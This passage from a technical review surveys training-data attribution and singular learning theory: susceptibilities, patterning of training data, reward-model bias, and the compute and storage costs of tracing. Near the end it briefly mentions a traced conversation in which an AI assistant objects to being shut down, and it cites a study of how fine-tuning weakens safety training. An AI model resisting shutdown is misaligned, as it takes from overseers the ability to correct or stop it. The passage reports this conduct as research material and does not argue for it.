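The best experimental evidence comes from Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* They typically trained between 10,000 and a million small networks on the same task and counted how often each set of answers to the test questions occurred. The frequencies closely matched estimates of the Bayesian probabilities, even though those probabilities varied over hundreds of orders of magnitude. The match held for several network designs and optimizers, with smaller differences depending on settings such as batch size.

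All of these tasks had only two possible answers, and Mingard and colleagues compared networks only after they had fitted the training data. Two processes can reach the same result without passing through the same stages. In the experiment with the dog and the sparrow, for example, the network saw all eight items at every step, so the number of examples never changed. The competition between $nL$ and $\lambda\log n$ therefore can't have produced the stages, unless training steps somehow act as additional data. The growth of small weights explains the stages without that assumption.

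Lee and colleagues call the link between Bayesian learning and SGD the main theoretical gap in their work. Their retraining results don't depend on that link, because they measured the effects directly in networks trained by gradient descent.

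## Can the response of a network's parts to data be measured and used to shape them?

The parameter settings sampled for a Bayesian influence function can also show how one part of the network, such as an attention head, would respond to a change in the data. If researchers can predict that response, they may be able to work backwards from a desired internal change to the training data that would produce it.

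### Counting the constrained directions

These methods build on the local learning coefficient, $\lambda$, which measures how tightly the loss constrains the parameters around a solution. Let $V(\epsilon)$ be the volume of nearby parameter settings whose loss is within $\epsilon$ of the solution's. As $\epsilon$ shrinks, this volume shrinks roughly like $\epsilon^\lambda$, so

$$\lambda = -\lim_{\epsilon\to0}\log_2\frac{V(\epsilon/2)}{V(\epsilon)}$$

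*Patterning* (Wang and Murfet, 2026) describes this as the number of extra bits needed to specify a setting whose loss is twice as close to the best.

Suppose a model has two parameters and its excess loss is $K = u^2+v^2$. The settings with $K<\epsilon$ fill a circle of area $\pi\epsilon$. Halving $\epsilon$ halves the area, so $\lambda=1$. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) gives the contrasting example $K=(u+v)^2$, where the loss depends only on the sum of the parameters. The low-loss settings then form a strip along the line $u+v=0$ whose width is proportional to $\sqrt\epsilon$. Halving $\epsilon$ divides the area by $\sqrt2$, so $\lambda=\tfrac12$ even though there are two parameters. In general, a direction with ordinary curvature adds $\tfrac12$, a direction in which the loss rises only as $u^4$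 adds $\tfrac14$, and a direction that doesn't affect the loss adds nothing.

Nobody can measure such volumes directly in a network with millions of parameters. Researchers instead take noisy gradient steps around the checkpoint $w^*$, as for the Bayesian influence function, and average the excess loss:

$$\hat\lambda = n\beta\,\big(\mathbb{E}[L(w)]-L(w^*)\big)$$

If the loss is quadratic, a direction with curvature $\mu$ contributes

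$$\frac12\cdot\frac{n\beta\mu}{n\beta\mu+\gamma}$$

where $\gamma$ is the strength of the pull back to the checkpoint. This is close to $\tfrac12$ when the curvature is well above $\gamma/n\beta$ and close to zero when it is well below. The estimate therefore depends on the sampler's settings as well as on the network.

### How one head responds to one token

To study a single component $C$, researchers vary only its parameters and keep all the others at their trained values. Let $\phi_C$ be the resulting excess loss. Its average over the samples, multiplied by $n\beta$, estimates the component's learning coefficient. In *Structural Inference*, Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked how this average would change if the token $y$ followed the context $x$ slightly more often in the training data.

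Suppose a fraction $h$ of the data consists of this one case. If its loss is $\ell_{xy}$, the average loss becomes $L+h(\ell_{xy}-L)$. Differentiating the average of $\phi_C$, as in the derivation of the Bayesian influence function, gives the per-token susceptibility:

$$\chi^C_{xy} = \frac{1}{n\beta}\,\frac{d}{dh}\mathbb{E}[\phi_C]\Big|_{h=0} = -\,\mathrm{Cov}\big(\phi_C,\;\ell_{xy}-L\big)$$

Suppose three sampled settings of a head raise the overall loss by 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 nats. At those settings, the loss on "Dursley" after "Mrs" exceeds the average loss by 0, 0.5 and 1 nats. The covariance between the two sets of numbers is 0.033, so the susceptibility is −0.033. Changes that damage the head also make "Dursley" harder to predict, which suggests that the head helps to predict it. Baker and colleagues subtract each head's average susceptibility over all tokens, then call a negative value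 expression and a positive one suppression.

The susceptibilities form a matrix with one row per component and one column per token in its context. A singular value decomposition, which Saxe and colleagues applied to training data, splits it into modes:

$$\chi=\sum_\alpha \sigma_\alpha\,u_\alpha v_\alpha^\top$$

Each mode links a pattern over components, $u_\alpha$, to a pattern over tokens, $v_\alpha$, with strength $\sigma_\alpha$.

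### What the responses revealed

Baker and colleagues applied this to a transformer with 3 million parameters, two layers of eight attention heads and no MLPs. In each layer, the strongest mode accounted for over 95% of the variation and had similar values for every head. This mode mostly separated the beginnings of words from their endings.

The second mode gave positive values to all the heads that earlier work had assigned to the induction circuit, and negative values to all the others. The circuit consisted of three heads in the first layer (two previous-token heads and one that attends to the current token) and two induction heads in the second. In the data, the mode contrasted word endings with repeated pairs of tokens. The same division between heads appeared in all four training runs, so it is very unlikely to be a coincidence. But this mode explained only 1.83% of the variation in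 the first layer and 0.39% in the second, so someone who didn't already know about induction heads might have overlooked it.

The susceptibilities correlated very little with the change in each token's loss when the researchers switched a head off. Baker and colleagues take this to mean that the method provides new information. It also means that ablation doesn't confirm their reading of negative values as expression.

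Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Embryology of a Language Model*, followed the same model through training. They represented each token by its 16 susceptibilities, one per head, and used UMAP to plot the tokens in a few dimensions. At step 900, different kinds of tokens were mostly mixed. Between steps 9,000 and 17,500, while the induction circuit was forming, repeated pairs moved away from the rest. The share of their variation along the second mode rose from 2.3% to 6.4%. Three other training runs produced a similar layout, although different heads took on the various roles.

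The drawings also showed a separate "fin" that nobody had been looking for. It was made up of spaces that follow other spaces, ordered roughly by how many came before. UMAP can distort distances, so the researchers also measured average susceptibilities directly, and these changed with the number of preceding spaces too. The model seems to count spaces, but it is not known how.

Wang and Murfet later changed the training text to see whether the fin would change. The fin lost its shape when they replaced runs of spaces with single spaces and retrained. When they instead randomly replaced half of the closing curly brackets with runs of up to 50 brackets, a similar fin appeared for brackets. However, they measured this new fin on the altered text, where a model trained on ordinary text might show something similar.

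Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026) measured the susceptibilities of 780,000 tokens in Pythia-14M in a larger study, *Towards Spectroscopy*. They linked each token to its nearest neighbors and found 510 clusters with few links to the outside. Asterisks that meant multiplication fell into a different cluster from those that marked italics. Different letters shared a cluster when they were variables after a multiplication sign.

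Gordon and colleagues suggest that tokens cluster when they follow their contexts for similar reasons. They derive this by splitting the true next-token probabilities into modes and showing that a token's susceptibility is a sum of the model's responses to those modes, with weights that depend only on the data. Nobody knows the true probabilities, so the explanation is hard to test directly.

Of the 510 clusters, 259 (50.8%) matched a sparse-autoencoder feature in Pythia-70M. This suggests the two methods find some of the same patterns, though many are simple, such as the comma in a list of email addresses. Gordon and colleagues caution against giving the exact figure much weight, because several features can fire on one token but each token belongs to at most one cluster. The clusters also remained coherent with susceptibilities from models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. But clustering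 from scratch with the larger models' susceptibilities gave fewer clusters, between 241 and 358, perhaps because sampling works less well in larger models.

### Working backwards to the data

Wang and Murfet use the response matrix to choose training data, which they call patterning. Let $dh$ list small changes in the weights of the training tokens, and let $d\mu$ list the resulting changes in the components' average excess losses. Ignoring a constant factor, the definition of susceptibility gives

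$$d\mu = \chi\,dh$$

To get a desired change $d\mu$, they need to solve this equation for $dh$. There are far more tokens than components, so many solutions exist, and the pseudo-inverse gives the smallest:

$$dh=\chi^{\dagger}d\mu=\sum_{\sigma_\alpha>0}\frac{1}{\sigma_\alpha}\,(u_\alpha\cdot d\mu)\,v_\alpha$$

This splits the desired change into modes and divides each part by the strength of its mode. Suppose there are only two components and two kinds of token:

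$$\chi=\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&0.5\end{pmatrix},\qquad \chi^{\dagger}=\begin{pmatrix}0.5&0\\0&2\end{pmatrix}$$

Changing the first component by 0.1 requires a weight change of 0.05, while the same change to the second requires 0.2. If the second entry were zero, no reweighting of these tokens would affect the second component.

Weak modes are also more sensitive to measurement error. If each entry could be off by 0.1, the change needed for the first component would be between 0.048 and 0.053, and for the second between 0.17 and 0.25. The equation holds only for small changes, so it is least reliable when the change needed is large. This matters for the induction circuit because its mode, judging by the shares of variation that Baker and colleagues report, is about 7 times weaker than the strongest one in the first layer and 16 times weaker in the second.

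### Speeding up or preventing the induction circuit

If the desired change is a single mode, the solution is that mode's pattern over tokens. Wang and Murfet therefore scored tokens by the second mode in the original 3-million-parameter model, then trained new models with each token's loss weighted according to its score. Tokens that scored strongly on the induction side got a weight of 0, 1, 2 or 4, depending on the setting. Tokens on the other side kept a weight of 1, and those in between got intermediate weights. They trained four models for each setting.

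With a weight of 0, induction heads almost entirely failed to form. With weights of 2 and 4, they formed sooner and reached higher prefix-matching scores. Models with normal weights usually had one induction head and sometimes two, while those with a weight of 4 often had three. Setting the weight to 0 also changed the heads' responses to word parts, word endings, numbers and opening brackets.

These results show that the matrix picks out tokens that matter for the circuit, but not that researchers need the matrix to find them. Şahin and colleagues largely prevented copying with a simple rule that omits repeated pairs from the loss, and Wang and Murfet did not include a rule like this among the four settings they compared. The experiment also tests only the direction of the effect, since nobody used the equation to predict how much sooner a head would form.

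Wang and Murfet fixed the data weights before training, but the experiment described by Lee and colleagues suggests that giving repeated pairs extra weight too early can delay the induction head. Quadrupling the weight of similar tokens throughout training probably worked because it included the later steps, when extra weight helps. Wang and Murfet plan to adjust the weights during training.

### Choosing between two algorithms

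The other main experiment used small transformers that classify sequences of parentheses as correctly nested or not. The training data left out sequences like ")(", which have equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses but are not correctly nested. A model could therefore get every training example right either by checking the nesting or by just comparing the two counts, and only its outputs on the omitted sequences show which rule it learned.

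Both rules reach zero loss, so singular learning theory predicts that a Bayesian learner will favor the one with the lower learning coefficient. To leading order, the odds in its favor are $n^{\Delta\lambda}$ to 1, where $n$ is the number of training examples and $\Delta\lambda$ is the difference between the coefficients. With 10,000 examples, a difference of 0.5 gives odds of 100 to 1. Wang and Murfet tried to raise the coefficient of one rule without raising that of the other. They measured how each training example affected both coefficients and looked for examples with a large difference between the two effects. The pseudo-inverse gives the same difference when the two sets of susceptibilities are uncorrelated and similar in size.

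Two kinds of example stood out. "Almost nested" sequences are correct except for two extra closing parentheses at the end. "Almost equal" sequences have nearly equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses, and tend to close parentheses before opening them. Checking nesting and only counting both lead a model to reject all of these sequences, so adding more of them gives no direct evidence for either rule. The researchers generated more of each kind and trained 100 models on each dataset. The table gives the average accuracy on the omitted sequences, which is near 1 for models that check nesting and near 0 for models that only count.

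| Training data | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.310 |
| More "almost nested" sequences | 0.004 |
| More "almost equal" sequences | 0.497 |

With more "almost nested" sequences, all 100 models learned to count. As intended, these sequences raised the learning coefficient of models that check nesting and hardly changed it for models that count.

The "almost equal" sequences also pushed the models in the intended direction, but not for the predicted reason. They were supposed to raise the counting rule's coefficient, but they lowered both rules' coefficients, the nesting rule's more. Wang and Murfet suggest that the change in the data was too large for the linear approximation. The experiment supports the link between lower coefficients and the rule that training favors, but only one of the two interventions affected the coefficients as predicted.

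### Reward models and simulated physics

In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) applied patterning to a 9-billion-parameter reward model. Reward models score answers and guide the training of other language models, and they often prefer long or heavily formatted answers regardless of content. The researchers used losses on a benchmark in place of internal components, which makes the susceptibilities essentially Bayesian influence functions. The correct answer has the more elaborate style in the benchmark's easy part, while the wrong answer does in the hard part. They aimed for worse performance on the easy part and better performance on the hard part.

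Over five seeds, accuracy on the hard part rose from 42.4% to 56.6%, while accuracy on the easy part fell from 87.6% to 73.6%. The gap between the two, a rough measure of the bias, shrank from 45 to 17 percentage points. But the model got no better at judging content. When both answers had the same style, its accuracy fell from 70.6% to 69.1%. The same weights also reduced the bias in 2- and 27-billion-parameter models of the same family, and to some extent in a Llama model. This suggests the weights reflect properties of the data and not just of one network.

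Hitchcock, Delaney and colleagues (2026), in *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data*, tested whether susceptibilities can predict which data make a task easier to learn. They trained a transformer to generate grids of empty and occupied cells in which a connected path of occupied cells runs from bottom to top. The susceptibilities suggested that sparser grids would help more, and models trained mostly on sparse grids learned to produce such paths sooner. In a second network, which simulated colliding particles, a susceptibility changed sign at about the time the network learned to handle collisions, but the timing is the only evidence that the two are linked.

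### A test against a known circuit

If the theory is right, a component that contributes more to a model's predictions should also have more tightly constrained parameters. Ji and colleagues tested this in Pythia-1B on a task where the model has to predict the right closing bracket in nested brackets of several types. They identified a circuit of 26 components using interventions alone. They then measured the loss around all 144 attention heads and MLPs at all 154 checkpoints, and compared this with how much the model's predictions changed when they switched each component off.

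Under standard settings, the usual sampler moved each weight by several times its typical size and changed the model's predictions, so the samples no longer described the trained network. Pulling the samples toward the trained weights strongly enough to prevent this almost completely hid the effect of the loss. Ji and colleagues therefore used only small changes that left the predictions nearly intact. Within this small range, the loss was almost perfectly quadratic. In one check, terms beyond the ordinary curvature typically made up about 0.03% of the estimate, so the learning coefficient added almost no information beyond the curvature.

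They next tested whether a component's geometry and causal effect change at the same time. The table gives median rank correlations between changes in the two from one checkpoint to the next, adjusted for the model's loss, weight size and training step. In the last column, the median effect over all components replaces the component's own effect.

| Measure of geometry | Component's own effect | Model-wide median effect |
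|---|---|---|
| Total curvature | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Number of constrained directions | 0.40 | 0.13 |
| Curvature when scaling the component's output | 0.97 | 0.12 |

Total curvature follows a component's effect, but it follows the model-wide trend almost equally well, so it is a poor guide to when a particular component starts to matter. The number of constrained directions, which is closest to the learning coefficient, is more specific, but for the 26 circuit components its correlation with their own effects is only 0.09. Ji and colleagues explain that these components mostly grow stronger in directions that are already constrained. The learning coefficient doesn't change with such growth. For example, it is $\tfrac12$ for both $(u+v)^2$ and $100(u+v)^2$. The third measure does best, unsurprisingly, because switching a component off is an extreme case of scaling its output.

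At the end of training, components' estimated learning coefficients and causal effects had a rank correlation of 0.64 on the synthetic brackets. This supports the basic link between geometry and function. On natural text with brackets, where the researchers hadn't identified a circuit, the correlation was only 0.16.

The study covers one model and one simple task, and it doesn't test susceptibilities or patterning. But it weakens the claim that estimates from the usual sampler describe the geometry close to a large trained network. Such estimates may still be informative. In Pythia-1B, the sampler's results tracked how well a probe could read the distance to the last unmatched bracket (0.46), while none of the local measures did. The retraining experiments also don't depend on what the sampler measures, because they check its predictions directly.

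### Are the sudden changes phase transitions?

A smooth process can make a skill improve slowly, then quickly, then slowly again, so this S-shaped curve is not enough to show one of singular learning theory's phase transitions. An attention head, for example, works only if its query, key, value and output matrices are all roughly right. While most of them are wrong, improving any one helps very little, so progress is slow. As they improve together, each makes the others more useful, and progress speeds up. The two-layer linear network behaves this way without any competition between solutions.

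Defenders of the theory distinguish two kinds of transition. In a dynamical transition, the network moves from near one solution to near another during training. In a Bayesian transition, the posterior shifts from one solution to another as the amount of data grows. They argue that a Bayesian transition often underlies a dynamical one, and that researchers can look for it by estimating learning coefficients. If the later solution has a lower loss and a higher coefficient, the theory predicts that a Bayesian learner would switch to it at some amount of data. But that switch need not determine when gradient descent moves between the solutions, and the smooth explanation could still account for the timing.

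The induction circuit in the 3-million-parameter model fits the smooth account at least as well. According to *Embryology of a Language Model*, the heads' response to repeated pairs began to grow slowly at around step 2,000 and sped up shortly before step 10,000. The parenthesis models are better evidence for distinct solutions, because on the original data they mostly ended up near one rule or the other. But that comparison involves only finished networks. Testing the same models at checkpoints throughout training would show whether any of them switch from one rule to the other, and how abruptly.

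## What does tracing cost?

Much of the evidence so far comes from small models, and one of the main reasons is that tracing takes a lot of computing resources. The methods differ in when they use these resources. In the table, a "question" means one quantity to trace, such as the output of a probe for French or the log-probability of one answer.

| Method | Saved during training | Computed once | Computed per question | Stored |
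|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crosscoder | Many checkpoints | Activations at every checkpoint, then the dictionary | Feature strengths on new text | The dictionary |
| Influence functions with EK-FAC | Final checkpoint | Curvature factors | Gradients of the question and of every document | The factors |
| Projected gradients | Final checkpoint | Gradients of every document | One gradient, then dot products | A short vector per document |
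| Unrolling | Checkpoints, optimizer state, data order | Any training steps whose states are missing | A backward pass through training | The state at some or all steps |
| Bayesian sampling | One checkpoint | Losses of every document at each sampled setting | The question's value at each sampled setting | A table of losses |
| Retraining | Seed and data order, to repeat the same run | Many training runs | A measurement on each model | The retrained models |

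Every method except the crosscoder also needs the training documents. A crosscoder can use any similar text, but it can be very large. The one that Ge and colleagues fitted to 32 checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B has 32,768 features. For each checkpoint, every feature has an encoder vector and a decoder vector of 4,096 numbers each. That comes to 8.6 billion parameters, compared with 6.9 billion in the model.

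### Five million documents

Suppose a researcher wants to trace a feature of a 7-billion-parameter model to 5 million documents of 512 tokens each, or 2.56 billion tokens. A gradient takes about 6 arithmetic operations per parameter and token, 2 to run the model forward and 4 to propagate back. One pass over the documents therefore takes

$$6 \times (7\times10^9) \times (2.56\times10^9) \approx 1.1\times10^{20}$$

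operations. At a realistic speed of $1.2\times10^{14}$ operations per second, this would take about 250 hours on one A100, the graphics processor (GPU) behind most of the measurements below. Training the model on the same documents would cost about as much, because training computes the same gradients. A pass over a full corpus of 2 trillion tokens would cost nearly 800 times more.

Storage is a bigger obstacle. Each document's gradient has one number per parameter and takes up 14 gigabytes at 2 bytes per number. The gradients for five million documents would fill 70 petabytes.

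Grosse and colleagues recomputed gradients for each search instead of storing them, and used them for dozens of questions at once. Searching separately for 100 questions would take $1.1\times10^{22}$ operations, while two batches of 50 would take about $2.2\times10^{20}$. But a question added after the search requires computing all the gradients again.

### Shrinking the gradients

The alternative is to store a random projection of each gradient, as TRAK does. With 65,536 numbers per document, this reduces storage from 70 petabytes to 655 gigabytes. Answering a new question then requires only computing one gradient, projecting it in the same way, and taking its dot product with each stored vector. The arithmetic takes less than a second on a GPU, so reading the vectors from disk takes most of the time.

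An ordinary projection would need an enormous random matrix. For a layer whose gradient $W$ has 4,096 rows and 16,384 columns, projecting to 4,096 numbers takes a matrix with 275 billion entries. Chang and colleagues instead multiply by a small random matrix on each side:

$$P_1\,W\,P_2^\top$$

The result is a 64-by-64 table, which also has 4,096 numbers, but $P_1$ and $P_2$ have only 1.3 million entries between them.

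Their method, TrackStar, combines this projection with several corrections. For a training passage or question $z$, it computes

$$u(z) = R^{-1/2}\,P\,\frac{\nabla L(z)}{\sqrt V}$$

and scores a passage by the cosine similarity between its vector and the question's. $V$ is the optimizer's running estimate of each parameter's squared gradient, $P$ is the projection, and $R$ stands in for the curvature among the projected numbers. Chang and colleagues estimate $R$ partly from the questions, so that wording common to all of them counts for less.

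Using the cosine instead of a plain dot product matters most. In the test that gives the model one extra training step on a retrieved passage, removing $R$ reduced the average gain from 2.11% to 1.95%. Also removing the cosine's normalization reduced it to 0.04%, because long, irrelevant passages have large gradients and then rank highest.

The vectors for all 365 million passages took up 87 terabytes. The gradient pass took about $7.7\times10^{21}$ operations by the 6-operation rule, around half as many as training, which went through the corpus twice.

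### What projection loses

Projection preserves similarities only approximately. If two gradients are unrelated, their measured cosine similarity is typically off by about $1/\sqrt d$, where $d$ is the number of stored values. With 65,536 values, the typical error is about 0.004, but the largest error among 5 million unrelated documents will be about 0.02, so a document with a true similarity of 0.01 can rank below some of them. With 4,096 values, the largest error would be about 0.08. The two-sided shortcut can add more noise.

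Chang and colleagues found that scores levelled off at around 65,536 values for their models with 154 million and 1 billion parameters. The 8-billion-parameter model's scores were still rising, but a larger index would have needed too much memory. They suspect that facts about many people and places are unusually hard to compress, so other questions may need fewer values.

Projection also limits which questions researchers can ask later. TrackStar mixes the parameters of four neighboring layers before storing them, so nobody can use its index to find the texts that affected a single attention head. Each index also covers only one checkpoint, so following a feature's sources through ten checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter model would take ten gradient passes and 6.6 terabytes of storage.

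Several methods from 2026 compress the gradients further. *LoRIF* (2026) approximates each projected table by the product of a few columns and rows. *Follow the Gradient* (2026), which studies how fine-tuning weakens safety training, uses a version that stores 64 numbers per layer instead of 1,024. *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (2026) needs less than 16 kilobytes per example, or under 80 gigabytes for 5 million documents. It was competitive with other compression methods that used over 100 times as much storage.

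*LoRIF* also appears to be the largest attribution run published in 2026. It covers a 70-billion-parameter model and 3.8 million fine-tuning examples, and answering a new question doesn't require recomputing the examples' gradients. The model is nearly nine times as large as the one Chang and colleagues traced, but the run covers about a hundredth as many examples, none of them from pretraining.

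### Measured costs

Kreer and colleagues found that Bayesian sampling was about 100 times faster than EK-FAC on the largest Pythia models they compared. Their test favored sampling because it measured the influence of only 400 short sequences on 18 questions. EK-FAC first had to estimate curvature from a million texts, and for Pythia-2.8B the resulting factors took up 41 gibibytes, nearly eight times as much as the model itself at 2 bytes per parameter. This preparation takes the same compute and storage whether the researcher then scores 400 sequences or 4 million.

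With millions of documents, EK-FAC becomes the faster method. Kreer and colleagues sampled 2,000 parameter settings, and each document needs a forward pass at every one. A forward pass takes 2 operations per parameter and token, so sampling takes 4,000, compared with 6 for a gradient. For the 5 million documents, sampling would take nearly 700 times as much compute as one gradient pass. EK-FAC was also about five times faster on a small image classifier, where estimating the curvature takes little time.

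Tracing a single attention head took Chen and colleagues 11.6 A100-hours for Pythia-14M, 47.3 for Pythia-160M, 80 for OLMo-2-1B and 384 for OLMo-2-7B. The largest model has about 500 times as many parameters as the smallest but took only 33 times as long. The paper calls this growth "sub-linear" in one place and approximately linear in another. The measurements fit "sub-linear" better, although the models didn't all process the same number of texts. One reason may be that small models use a GPU inefficiently. By the 6-operation rule, the arithmetic for Pythia-14M should have taken less than half an hour.

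Unrolling requires much more storage. With the Adam optimizer, the state of a 7-billion-parameter model has three numbers per parameter, which take 84 gigabytes at 4 bytes each. Saving the state at all 143,000 steps of a run as long as Pythia's would take 12 petabytes. *Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of saving only some of the states and repeating the steps in between. In MAGIC's original scheme, the number of saved states grows with the logarithm of the run's length, but so does the computation per step. In *Bergson*'s own scheme, the total computation stays proportional to the run's length, and the number of saved states grows with the square root of that length. For the 143,000-step run, that is about 380 states, or 32 terabytes, ignoring constant factors.

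Quirke and colleagues also measured how much the extra computation improves predictions. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on Wikipedia text and retrained it on 400 subsets of the data. MAGIC predicted the results with a linear datamodeling score of 0.983, compared with 0.387 for SOURCE, 0.257 for EK-FAC and 0.184 for TrackStar. They recommend using the method closest to full unrolling that a researcher has the compute to run. This is reasonable advice for short fine-tuning runs like theirs, but *MathaMAGICal* found that full unrolling failed over a long training run even when there was enough compute for it.

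### Software

Bergson, the library the paper describes, includes the first public implementations of MAGIC, SOURCE and TrackStar. Kronfluence specializes in EK-FAC and related methods. A third library, dattri, offers many methods, but mainly for comparing them on small models.

Quirke and colleagues tested how large a model each library could handle on one machine with eight A100s. For plain gradient dot products, Bergson reached 72 billion parameters, Kronfluence 32 billion and dattri 1.5 billion. With EK-FAC, Bergson and Kronfluence both reached 14 billion, and dattri 0.77 billion. The comparison comes from Bergson's developers and measured only whether a calculation finished, not how long it would take on a large corpus. *dattri-LLM* (2026) has since introduced a library for larger language models that can capture gradients in existing training code and reuse them for later questions.

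Another way to reduce the resources needed is to train and trace only an adapter, a set of small matrices added to a model's layers. This option exists only for fine-tuning. Quirke and colleagues trained an adapter and traced it with MAGIC for a 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on 130 million tokens, mostly about biology. Removing the 10% of tokens with the most influence on biosecurity questions raised the model's loss on those questions by 0.062, compared with 0.003 for removing random tokens.

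### Cheaper searches and what they miss

Researchers can search a sample of the corpus. Grosse and colleagues did this, and they warn that they probably missed passages more influential than those they found. A random 1% sample has a 1% chance of including the single most influential document and a 63% chance of including at least one of the top 100. Samples are therefore better for learning which kinds of text matter than for finding a particular source.

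Testing a method on a small sample can also make it look better than it is. Chang and colleagues scored TRAK on a scale where 1 means that a sentence stating the fact always ranks first. It scored 0.401 when it picked such sentences out from among 300 others, but 0.001 when it searched all 19.6 million sentences in the collection.

Grosse and colleagues also tried scoring only passages that share distinctive words with the question. This can work surprisingly well. For a conversation in which an AI assistant objects to being shut down, this method found a monologue about living through days of chronic illness. But a keyword filter is likely to discard passages that share only a theme with the question, and these are often the most influential passages for large models.

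Attributing only a window of training saves far more. For Pythia-14M's induction head, Chen and colleagues scored the texts from 1,000 of the 143,000 steps, or 0.7% of the run. Short windows also make unrolling more accurate. However, Chen and colleagues chose the window by when the head's score rose, so they could not see which earlier texts had prepared the network for the change. They also had to retrain the models to get closely spaced checkpoints.

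Restricting the calculation to one component mainly saves storage. An attention head in OLMo-2-7B has about 2.1 million parameters, so its full gradients for 5 million documents would fit in 21 terabytes without projection. The computation falls by only one to two thirds, because each document still has to pass forward through the whole model and back to the head's layer. The restricted calculation may also miss documents that affect the head mainly through other components.

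Researchers can also trace a small model in place of a large one. Chen and colleagues traced Pythia-14M in a quarter of the time that Pythia-160M took, and the templates from the smaller model's texts worked in both models. But they were tracing induction heads, a simple mechanism that both models have. Using a small model is riskier for abstract behavior, where the influential passages can change greatly with model size. A feature that exists only in the large model can't be traced in the small one.

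*Influcoder* (2026) trains a small text encoder to reproduce a language model's influence rankings. The encoder processes examples 18 times as fast as the quickest comparable substitute. But at best, it reproduces the original rankings, including their errors.

### Who has access?

A university group with a moderate budget can trace small models. Chen and colleagues used about 800 GPU-hours for training and evaluation. But *MathaMAGICal* did not run TrackStar or SOURCE because they were too expensive, even on models with at most 152 million parameters.

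For larger models, access is often the harder problem. Developers have commercial and legal reasons to keep their training data private, and Llama and Qwen, two widely used families of open models, come with only their final parameters. As Quirke and colleagues point out, outsiders can therefore unroll only the fine-tuning they do themselves. They can still calculate an influence score for any text, but the score can't show that a feature came from that text unless they know the model was trained on it.

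Outsiders who want to study pretraining therefore mostly use Pythia and OLMo, or train their own models on public data. The largest studies involved the models' developers. Grosse and colleagues studied Anthropic's models, Ruis and colleagues studied Cohere's, and Chang and colleagues studied a model they trained at Google DeepMind.

Developers also need less computation for tracing than outsiders, who have to recompute all the gradients that developers already have during training. Quirke and colleagues estimate that recording the gradients during training makes it take about 17% longer.
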